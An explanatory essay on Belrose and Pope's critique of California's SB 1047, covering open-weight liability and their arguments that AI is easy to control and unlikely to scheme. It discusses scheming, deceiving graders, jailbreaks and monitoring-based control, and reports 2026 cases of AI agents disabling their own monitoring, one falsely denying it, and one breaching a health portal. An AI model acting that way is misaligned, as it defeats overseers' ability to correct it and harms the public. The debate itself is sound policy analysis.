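# Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's objections to California's SB 1047

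## The bill and its two critics

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a crippling cyberattack. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill set off a wider argument about innovation, safety and how much of AI policy should be left to the states, as Kohler (2024) observed in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

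Much of the opposition to the bill came from companies, investors and trade associations, but Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are researchers who work on understanding AI systems. Both think such systems are unlikely to escape human control. Pope also argued that the bill could amount to a ban on the best models that the public can download, whatever its drafters intended.

### Two researchers and a website

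Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University when the university profiled him in *The conscience of AI* in February 2024. According to the profile, he finished a degree in physics and applied mathematics in 2019 believing that the default path of AI development "would end quite poorly for us". That belief drew him to alignment, the effort to make AI systems understand human values and act on them. He and his supervisor, Xiaoli Fern, studied how a language model classifies text by looking for the smallest changes to a film review that would switch the model's classification from positive to negative. The work made him less worried, and by the time of the profile he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%.

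In September 2023, Pope's best-known essay won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest on AI run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It argued against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities jump suddenly into many new domains while its alignment fails to keep up. People who take the scenario seriously often cite human evolution as a precedent, since our ancestors went from apes to a spacefaring species very fast by geological standards. Pope replied that this happened for specific, mechanistic reasons, so it is evidence for the scenario only if the same reasons hold in AI research, and he argued that they do not. If he is right, a main argument for it fails, though the scenario could still happen in some other way.

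Pope's fears about AI concern what people might do with it. He told Oregon State University that he worries that too few people will control the technology, that governments or companies will use it to censor more effectively, and that it could bring about a "values lock-in" in which social progress stops. These fears give him a reason to care about freely available models, whatever his view on extinction.

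In November 2024, when Machine Learning Street Talk released the long podcast interview *Nora Belrose*, Belrose was head of interpretability research at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its models openly. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Belrose's technical work includes least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method that removes a chosen concept, such as a person's gender, from a network's internal representations while disturbing the rest as little as possible.

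Belrose and Pope founded AI Optimism, a group and website, in late 2023. Its opening essay, "AI is easy to control", put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The name caused some confusion. *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)* (von Wendt, 2023), a reaction dated 3 December, treated optimism as a general stance towards life, helpful in some situations and delusional in others. The founders used the word more narrowly, to mean a belief that alignment is easy, together with a few ethical and political values.

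### The bill in spring 2024

Wiener amended SB 1047 repeatedly, and many later disputes about it arose because people had different versions in mind. The critics first encountered the spring version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of the 20 March text, describes that version's main parts.

The duties fell on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In spring 2024 that threshold was higher than the estimated total for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and the only open model that seemed likely to come near it was a version of Llama 3 that Meta was still preparing. A model was also covered if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model above that threshold. This second test mattered because training methods improve,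 so a later developer might reach the same ability with far less computing power.

What the drafters wanted to prevent was a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use a covered model to bring about one of four kinds of harm:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
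- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously in a way that would be criminal in a human;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Each of the four harms would have counted only if it was significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model, so harm from a model that merely repeated information found in any library would not have counted.

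A developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The March text called this a "positive safety determination"; a revision that spring renamed it the "limited duty exemption". One way to earn it was to show that the new model was no more capable than a model already exempt or outside the bill's duties. The perjury clause alarmed people. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. However, perjury requires a knowing lie, and a developer who had wrongly certified a model in good faith would face no penalty under the bill if it reported the error within 30 days and stopped operating the model until it complied.

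Before training, a developer without the exemption had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol, the centre of the scheme, set out how the developer would prevent critical harms and which tests it would run to look for hazardous capabilities. After training, the developer had to run those tests. Before release, it had to add reasonable safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It then had to submit annual certifications, and it had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

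Developers sent these papers to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, but did not need a licence or approval from it. The Attorney General could sue to enforce the bill. A court could then award damages or order the deletion of a model and its weights, but only after actual harm or if there was an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties ran up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

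### A released model and its descendants

An example explains three terms that recur in the dispute. Suppose Meta trains a covered model and publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model behaves. The model is now an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. If a small company then trains a copy a little further on legal contracts, that extra training is fine-tuning, and the resulting contract-drafting model is a derivative model.

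Under the spring version of the bill, the small company had no duties, because they stayed with Meta as the original developer. Supporters thought this was generous to small firms. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the favourable view that once the large company has tested and released its model, third-party developers can do what they like with it without running their own tests.

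If the second company fine-tuned the model on chemical-weapons manuals instead of contracts, the duties would still rest with Meta. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a capability counted as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, and the original developer had to take reasonable measures to stop people from building dangerous derivatives. The spring definition of a derivative covered modified and unmodified copies, as well as any combination of a model with other software. It set no limit on how much further training a second developer could do before becoming responsible for the result.

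### Backers, votes and veto

In California a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organisations that promote it, and SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, endorsed the bill. The third, Yann LeCun, signed the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom to veto it.

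Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was the supporter of SB 1047 who engaged most closely with Belrose and Pope. He read the bill line by line and defended it against many objections, but he conceded that some were right about faults in the drafting and proposed fixes.

Wiener introduced the bill in early 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Heavier revision began in the Assembly. For a hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) set out amendments that removed the limited duty exemption, limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and set a threshold of fine-tuning above which the new developer became responsible for the model. The committee favoured the bill and described its requirements as "not onerous". Further amendments in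 August replaced the bill's standard of precaution, "reasonable assurance", with "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law.

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 in the last week of August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 on 29 August. These totals come from the legislative record as reproduced by FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site. Other figures circulate because Wiener's press releases give different totals. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49 to 15 in the Assembly, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29 to 9 in the Senate. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

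Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but supported other AI regulation. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a body of the Council of Europe, noted his statement that he had approved 17 laws on generative AI within 30 days, most of them about deepfakes and digital likenesses. According to a later release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto and asked them for "workable guardrails" based on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, their capabilities and their risks. This suggests he thought SB 1047 went further than the evidence supported. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the decision "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". On a podcast from Lawfare, a legal publication, Kevin Frazier found it ironic that some critics attacked the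 bill for containing too little and others for attempting too much at once.

### What each critic said about the bill

Pope objected to SB 1047 in a few short posts during the week of 28 April 2024, when opposition to the bill broke out on the social network X. He invited readers to correct him if he had misread the bill's text.

Pope's broadest charge was that the bill could, in several ways, end up "de facto banning" any open model better than those already available. Under its definition of a derivative, a second developer could train a harmless open model into something dangerous and leave the first developer responsible for the result. Pope also asked whether, if fraudsters attach malware to innocuous emails written by a model, the combination counts as a derivative model and the model's developer is liable for the fraud.

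Pope also argued that ordinary cybercrime could put an open model over the bill's $500 million damage threshold. He cited an FBI report that put cybercrime damage in 2023 at about $12.5 billion, and supposed that some 5% of cybercriminals would use whichever open model was the most capable at the time. Their share of the damage would be $625 million, even if the model had not made their attacks any worse. He argued more generally that $500 million is small relative to a whole economy, so any open model useful enough to matter would eventually have side effects that large.

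Mowshowitz replied to Pope by name. He read the $500 million provisions much more narrowly, but he thought it reasonable to worry that a court or an official might read them broadly, and he suggested clearer wording. The Chamber of Progress later listed Pope, as a "Machine Learning Researcher", among the issue experts opposed to the bill. The entry has no quotation and adds nothing to the posts.

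Belrose does not appear to have published any statement about SB 1047, and the trade group's list does not include her. Neither she nor Pope is among the 228 signatories of the *Open Letter*. On 8 August her employer, EleutherAI, joined Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in a letter to Wiener, which Mozilla (2024) published. The three organisations supported the aim of responsible development but asked for changes to the bill's "fundamental structure" to protect open-source work. They signed as organisations, so the letter is not evidence of Belrose's own view. Her documented part in the case against the bill is the argument about risk that she and Pope had developed before Wiener introduced the bill.

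## Were the feared catastrophes too speculative for a law?

If Belrose and Pope are right that people are very unlikely to lose control of AI, one of the dangers behind SB 1047 was remote. But the bill also covered attacks that people might carry out with an AI that obeys them, and the argument does not address those. None of the essays in which they made their case discusses the bill, so whether their view of AI counts against it has to be examined separately.

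### Why they expect AI to stay controllable

"AI is easy to control" argues from a comparison with people and animals. Parents and pet owners cannot see or edit what happens in a brain, so they shape behaviour from outside with rewards, punishments and examples. These crude methods work fairly well. The developers of an artificial neural network can do much more, because the network is a computer program and they can read and change every weight in it. Belrose had called this the "white box argument" earlier in 2023, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research.

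The name misled some readers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects advanced AI to be extremely hard to align, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Pope, speaking only for himself, replied that the argument had almost nothing to do with understanding and was about training, which can reshape a network even if the people doing the training have no idea how the network works.

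Training uses gradient descent. A computer scores the network's output, works out which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes and repeats the cycle many times. The calculation covers everything inside the network that affects the output. In Belrose's example, an AI is secretly planning to kill you. The planning does nothing to raise the score, so training will tend to break up the circuitry behind it and reuse it for something that does. Developers can also test an AI in many simulated situations and wipe its memory each time so that it cannot adapt to the tests, which psychologists cannot do with people.

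Language models learn mostly from human writing, which is full of judgements about right and wrong. Belrose and Pope argued that the values almost everyone in a society shares must be fairly simple, since children learn them within a few years. A model, they argued, should therefore learn them early. In the reply to Soares, Pope said that as models improve, developers will build an AI with human values before they build one able to destroy civilisation.

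Belrose and Pope extended the conclusion to AI smarter than people. Each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, and they thought this could continue "even to very high levels of capability".

### What the 1% covers

Belrose and Pope put the chance of a loss of control "leading to human extinction or a similarly catastrophic 'AI takeover'" at 1%, and called it "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk". Mikhail Samin, a campaigner for a moratorium, quoted their description of the outcome in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*. Although the estimate covered both extinction and takeover, Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, gave the 1% as a risk of extinction and then disputed it as a risk of takeover, which some people might survive.

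On either reading, the estimate leaves out many of the harms the bill covered, such as a terrorist using an obedient model to make a weapon, or an AI agent doing a billion dollars of damage before it is switched off. Someone could accept the 1% estimate and still think such events likely.

The estimate is low compared with those of other prominent figures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". These estimates cover different events, since some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The spread suggests that nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability.

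A 1% chance of extinction is also not small by the standards of ordinary regulation. With roughly eight billion people alive, it amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. Whether that justifies a particular law depends on how much the law would reduce the risk and how large its drawbacks would be. The optimists' essays contain no estimate of either for SB 1047.

### The argument about scheming

An AI that behaved well in training just so that it could gain power later would undermine much of the reasoning above, because its developers would see nothing to correct. Researchers call this scheming. According to one argument, which Joe Carlsmith examined in a report, training seems more likely to produce a schemer because many more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would make it behave well sincerely.

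Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. They gave the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. It succeeds even though, of the functions that fit those examples, vastly more get the remaining sums wrong than get them right. Networks can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and these lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. The number of bad solutions is therefore little help in predicting which solution training will produce. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

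The example is a good answer to the bare counting argument, but it does not justify a figure of 0.1%, because refuting one reason to expect scheming does not show that scheming is rare. Samin pointed out that an AI with an alien goal would score well in training if it understood that it had to, and its score would then give gradient descent no basis for changing the goal. Testing a network on new sums shows whether it has learned to add, but a schemer would pass the tests it was given.

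A later comment under the counting essay described an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem. The experiment gives both sides some support, since it shows that training can instil the wrong goal without any outward sign, and that a small change to the training can correct it if someone thinks to test for the fault.

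### Byrnes, Marks and the answer from Belrose

Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might behave, had two main objections. The first was that even if controlling AI has an easy technical solution, not everyone would use it. Byrnes expected some people to build an AI that single-mindedly pursues something they badly want, such as a fortune, a scientific prize or victory in a war. Others would do it out of curiosity, or because they think AI ought to be free. The world would then contain both uncontrolled and supervised AIs, and the outcome would depend on competition, regulation and whether attack is easier than defence. Byrnes leaned towards pessimism and did not see how careful thought about these questions could produce an estimate of 1%.

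Byrnes's second objection was that the essay assumes an AI trained much like today's language models. A more brain-like AI would keep learning while in use, so he thought the results of experiments on an earlier version might not hold for the current one. He also observed that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain's learning process erasing it.

Belrose answered in the comments, without consulting Pope, and "flatly" denied that the arguments depend on AI resembling a language model. She said they hold as long as developers use training that adjusts the network directly. Developers could let an AI keep learning during their experiments and see what happened. They could also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or restore an earlier version. This is a fair answer to much of the second objection. Her comment did not address the first,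 which matters more in a dispute about legislation. If safe methods exist and are easy, a law requiring them adds little work for careful developers and serves to bind careless ones.

In a separate response beneath Byrnes's article, Sam Marks agreed with the optimists that developers have advantages with neural networks that nobody has with people, that evolution is a misleading guide to AI training, and that AI systems should be able to imitate human moral judgements. His doubts concerned systems much smarter than any human, working where people cannot easily check on them. Human graders reward answers that look good to them, so a very capable AI might learn to produce answers with errors too subtle for the graders to catch. A network's tendency towards simple solutions would not help if deception earned more reward. The problem could also appear suddenly, since an AI gains nothing by trying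 to trick its graders until it is capable enough to succeed.

Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, pointed out that the essay does address superhuman AI, by proposing that each generation help to control the next. He thought this would work if every generation really shared its overseers' aims. It might fail if developers had only a weaker kind of control, in which monitoring and other safeguards stop an untrustworthy AI from causing a disaster while it does useful work. Marks guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and asked them for more than a feeling that gradual improvement should succeed. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes OpenAI's own 2023 statement that its methods relied on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence. Using each generation to control the next is the least secure part of Belrose and Pope's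 case, and their 1% estimate depends heavily on it.

### An obedient model in the wrong hands

An AI could contribute to two of the harms named in SB 1047, mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, by obeying a person who asks for help with them. Making AI easier to control does not remove this danger, because the person in control may be the attacker.

Belrose and Pope denied that "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, are evidence that AI is hard to control. They argued that a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. Marks replied that if a developer wants a model never to produce racist text, and a user gets some with a little effort, the developer has failed and the attacker has succeeded. Both descriptions are accurate. A human is in charge throughout a jailbreak, which is reassuring to someone worried that AI will seize power but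 not to someone worried that people will use AI to make nerve gas.

In the essay against a pause, Belrose had distinguished alignment, which means that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, from robustness, which means that it resists manipulation. Belrose wrote that even the best people can be manipulated, but that too much robustness could be harmful because it might lead an AI to treat its users as enemies. The bill's demand for safeguards before release was largely a demand for robustness. Belrose's concern is therefore a reason for care in deciding how strong those safeguards should be, but it does not make misuse less likely.

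The optimists' argument is most relevant to the bill's provision about costly crimes that a model commits on its own. If training reliably gives AI decent values, such conduct should be rare. But the argument only partly applies even there, because an agent could do enough damage to meet the bill's threshold by pursuing an ordinary task too aggressively, without planning to deceive anyone or being able to take over the world. The 1% and 0.1% figures don't measure the chance of that.

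### Whether a law should wait for evidence

Belrose's essay against a pause comes closest to a general view of AI regulation. In it, Belrose argued that supporters of a moratorium bear the burden of proof, since governments do not pause most new technologies, and that the benefits of "heavy-handed government action" must clearly and significantly outweigh its downsides. Belrose expected a pause to leave safety researchers with only older models to study and to push development underground or to countries with looser rules. Computer chips would also keep improving during the pause, so AI might leap ahead once the pause ended.

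These objections to a pause apply only partly to SB 1047, which would have let developers keep training larger models. The bill therefore would not have set up a sudden leap in capabilities, though a costly rule in one state might still have driven some work elsewhere. Belrose's own reasoning about research gives the bill some support. She argued in the essay that developers make AI safe by watching how it behaves, correcting it and trying again, and that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from progress too abrupt for this to work. Requiring developers to test each new model before release is consistent with that reasoning, unless the requirement keeps models away from the outside researchers who would study them.

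In August 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's legislative leaders in support of the bill. They acknowledged that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but judged the risks probable and serious enough to make safety testing necessary, and called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Bengio made a similar case in *Fortune* that month, describing the bill as a light-touch first step that left companies to assess their own models. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, supported the bill on his blog, although OpenAI opposed it.

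Other critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and thought the law should wait for evidence of catastrophic risk. They included Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of California in Congress. In a letter to Wiener, Lofgren objected that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters at the expense of harms already visible, such as deepfakes and discrimination, and that the science of testing models was too young to support the bill's requirements. Neither critic's argument depends on Belrose and Pope's claim that AI is easy to control.

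Lofgren's point about testing was the stronger of the two, because a company cannot be confident it is complying if nobody agrees on what a good test is. Waiting for evidence of harm is harder to defend when the harm is a mass-casualty attack, since the clearest evidence would be the attack itself. Tests of what a model can do are the next best evidence, and the bill would have required developers to run them.

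### The evidence by the end of 2026

Evidence of that kind has since appeared for cyberattacks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practice attacks, and this one imitated a well-protected company. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

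The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than intended. But the network had no planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get in. The result shows that the ability at issue in the bill's cyberattack provision is no longer hypothetical, though it does not show that a criminal could shut down a power grid for $168. Because the models were doing what the testers told them to do, the result is evidence about misuse and does not affect the optimists' case about control.

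The evidence on control comes from OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October 2026, *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent broke into an Australian government health portal, according to *Information Age* in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Later that month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

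These cases count somewhat against the optimists. None came near the bill's damage threshold, and none shows an AI with a long-term plan to seize power, so they do not refute the 1% or 0.1% estimates. Belrose and Pope could also say that OpenAI noticed the misconduct and can train against it, which is how they expect AI to become safer. But that expectation depends on noticing and correcting misconduct, and an agent that weakens its own monitoring interferes with both. The health portal case also resembles, on a smaller scale, the autonomous crime that the bill's authors had in mind, and it happened without anyone losing control of AI in the sense used for the 1% estimate.

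## Would the bill have discouraged open-weight releases?

Misuse is harder to prevent once a model's weights are public. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and shut the model off. If it releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot take the weights back. Pope feared that SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for what other people did with these copies, and he gave examples involving retraining and fraudulent emails.

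### Retraining a harmless model

Pope's example of a harmless model retrained into a dangerous one relied on the bill's broad definition of a derivative. The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) excluded only "entirely independently trained" models from that definition.

Mowshowitz illustrated the problem with an imaginary company, Acme, that takes Meta's largest Llama 3 model and trains it for another 10^27 operations. Meta's own training run took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to the journalist Timothy Lee's article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* in Understanding AI. Acme would therefore have done about 26 times as much computation as Meta, yet Meta would have remained responsible for Acme's model. The clause would also have let Acme escape the bill's requirements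 by starting from somebody else's model. Another critic argued that on this reading a developer might not even be able to publish untrained weights.

This responsibility gave developers a reason to keep their weights private. A developer had to add safeguards against dangerous derivatives before release and set reasonable requirements for the people who built them. Even a company that tests its own model cannot test what a stranger will build from it next year with far more computing power.

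In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepted the legal point but thought such retraining would be weird, because anyone with tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing power should probably build their own model. That makes Pope's case improbable, but the clause is still flawed. Mowshowitz presumed that courts would reject such an absurd result but still wanted the wording fixed.

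### Where Mowshowitz stopped agreeing

Under Mowshowitz's proposal, anyone who used more than 25% of a model's original training computation to train it further, or more than 10^26 operations if that was lower, would become responsible for the new model in place of the original developer.

Mowshowitz disagreed that a developer should be free of responsibility when the retraining is cheap. Nick Moran, another critic, had compared the clause to a ban on selling blank books, since a buyer might write anything in them. Moran imagined a model that had learned no chemistry until somebody fine-tuned it on chemical-weapons manuals. Mowshowitz replied that a blank book accounts for almost none of the cost of the finished one, whereas in Moran's example the developer had done nearly all the work and the fine-tuning cost very little. He thought the developer should be responsible for the result if the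 fine-tuned model gave substantially more help than the manuals alone.

Charles Foster raised a harder case, in which one developer releases a safe model, a second releases an unsafe one, and a third party cheaply combines them. The first developer is plainly not at fault, but a limit on further training would not protect it. In response, Mowshowitz proposed changing the bill's standard of comparison so that an ability would count as hazardous only if it gave criminals something they could not get from covered models already known to be safe.

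Mowshowitz also conceded much of Pope's prediction. Nobody knew how to publish tamper-resistant weights, and he wrote that if this remained true, the bill might impose a "de facto cap" on the capabilities of open models, at some unknown level above GPT-4. Pope had written of "de facto banning". They disagreed about whether such a limit would be a fault. Mowshowitz told Lee that if the bill stopped a company from releasing a model, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Whether he was right depends on how much the withheld models would actually have helped people create or use mass-casualty weapons, or cause comparable harm.

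### Malware attached to innocuous emails

Pope's other example relied on a different part of the definition, which counted "a combination of an artificial intelligence model with other software" as a derivative. In it, a harmless model generates the emails, and fraudsters add the malware.

If the fraudsters paste the text into a message and attach an infected file, the clause does not seem to apply, because they have combined malware with the model's output rather than with the model. But if they build a program in which the model writes the messages and other code attaches the malware and sends them, the program fits the definition quite well. The original developer would then have been the only developer with duties.

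Those duties applied only to the bill's listed harms, which had to be significantly harder to cause "without access to a covered model". This test was loose because it did not compare one covered model with another. If every covered model could write a persuasive email, fraud would be harder without access to any of them, and a developer whose model was used for fraud could not defend itself by pointing out that the others could do the same. Mowshowitz accepted that the wording needed work. He suggested stating that generally useful abilities, such as helping people sort their email, could not count as hazardous, and that a harm must be acute and not just a side effect of beneficial use.

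### A limit on derivatives

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. In June Wiener adopted a limit close to the one Mowshowitz had proposed. A model stopped being a derivative once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. The original developer had to give others enough information to tell whether they had exceeded that limit. The same revision tightened the comparison in the email example, so that an ability freely available from models with a limited duty exemption no longer counted against anyone.

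A later version, summarised by the law firm Foley, replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. This helped the developers of very large models. Under the percentage rule, the developer of a model trained with 10^27 operations would have been responsible for modifications using up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than eight times the fixed limit.

In August Wiener added a cost test. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and that no agency could change that figure. A second developer also had to reach the computing limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. In July 2024 Lee estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, which implies about $30 million for 3 × 10^25. The original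 developer would therefore have remained responsible for some modifications that cost well over $10 million, at least until prices fell.

The final text that the California Legislature sent to Newsom was still poorly drafted. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out a copy that someone has fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars, the case that Mowshowitz and the critics had argued about most. The drafters almost certainly meant to include it. A developer's safety protocol had to cover the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and the bill required courts to read it liberally in keeping with its purposes. But a company deciding whether to publish a model would have had to rely on a court to overlook the mistake.

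### Shutting down copies

Many open-source developers objected to the requirement that a developer be able to shut its model down. The April definition of a shutdown covered copies "within custody, control, or possession of a person", without making clear which person. If "a person" meant anyone who had downloaded the weights, no open-weight developer could have complied.

Mowshowitz read the shutdown duty as limited to the developer's own copies, and Wiener confirmed this at a town hall, according to Transformer's news report *Wiener*. Wiener then wrote the limit into the bill, and in the final version a shutdown applied to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". In July, he told Kelsey Piper in an interview for Vox that this had been among the top concerns of "person after person", and that open-source developers would not be responsible for shutting down models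 no longer in their possession.

In August, House Science Committee Democrats still warned Wiener that "kill switches" would "decimate" the businesses that grow up around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could shut down. That might trouble a firm that rents access to a model on the developer's servers, but it does not apply to a firm running its own downloaded copy, which the developer had no duty or means to switch off. The committee's Democrats made a better point by citing a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open-weight models and not restrict them for the time being.

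Mowshowitz noted that the amendment had a drawback for safety. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, nobody could recall it. The bill could therefore do much about an open model only when its developer was deciding whether to release it, which made the standard of care for that decision even more important.

### What Meta's lawyers would have had to decide

Wiener said repeatedly that he did not want to harm open source. Lee reported that he told an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator in July, "I support open source." He told Piper that developers already faced much broader liability under ordinary negligence law, because anyone can bring a negligence claim, while only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. He compared developers to car engine makers, whom people can already sue if a negligent design contributes to a crash.

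He also told Piper that once someone had made "more than minimal changes" or significant changes to a model, it would at some point become a new model and the original developer would no longer be liable. This was too reassuring, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than the limit in any version of the bill.

Lee's analysis of Meta's position started from this gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, fell below the bill's computing threshold, but its next generation might exceed it. Meta trains its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks and bomb-making, but it probably cannot stop other people from training those refusals away. Lee wrote that if Meta had to give assurance about the altered copies too, it might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private.

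Lee compared this to requiring truck makers to certify that nobody will fill a truck with fertiliser and diesel fuel to make a bomb. He expected models to help defenders find security flaws as well as help attackers exploit them, and could not tell whether Meta could cite the benefits to defenders in court. Big companies' lawyers tend to advise the safest course when a law is unclear. Lee therefore thought the bill could produce a market in which the strongest models were private and the open ones much weaker, which would hurt start-ups that cannot afford to train their own.

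Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made a similar case in their letter of 8 August, writing that the maker of a word processor cannot reasonably give assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. They objected in particular to requiring tests that would provide such assurance for derivative models. The bill stated only that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty, without specifying how much certainty was required. The signatories wanted the law to divide responsibility among everyone who develops and uses a model, according to what each could technically do to prevent harm.

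The word processor and the truck are good analogies for the malware emails, where the product gives a criminal only ordinary help. They are weaker for a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because a word processor doesn't supply the expertise the amateur lacks. Neither analogy shows how thoroughly a developer should check a model whose abilities are still unknown before publishing it.

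A week after the letter, Calvin announced the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. A developer would now have to do what a reasonable person would do in its situation, without having to vouch for the outcome. This partly answered Lee's question about benefits, because negligence law generally weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk it reduces. But the final text listed four considerations for courts, all concerning the quality of the developer's safety protocol and its handling of risk. None mentioned the value of an open release to defenders, researchers or small firms, though the list was not exclusive and Meta could still have raised it.

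Meta also could not have used its licence to shift its liability under the bill to someone else. The final text, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), has a clause voiding any contract that does this in exchange for the use of a developer's product.

### The two examples under the final text

Acme's retraining of Llama would no longer have been Meta's responsibility. A run of 10^27 operations is more than 30 times the limit for a derivative, so Acme would have become the developer of a new covered model. The run would have cost about $1 billion at Lee's 2024 price. If Meta's original model had been large enough to be covered, Meta's testing procedure would still have had to address the chance that someone might use it to create another dangerous model.

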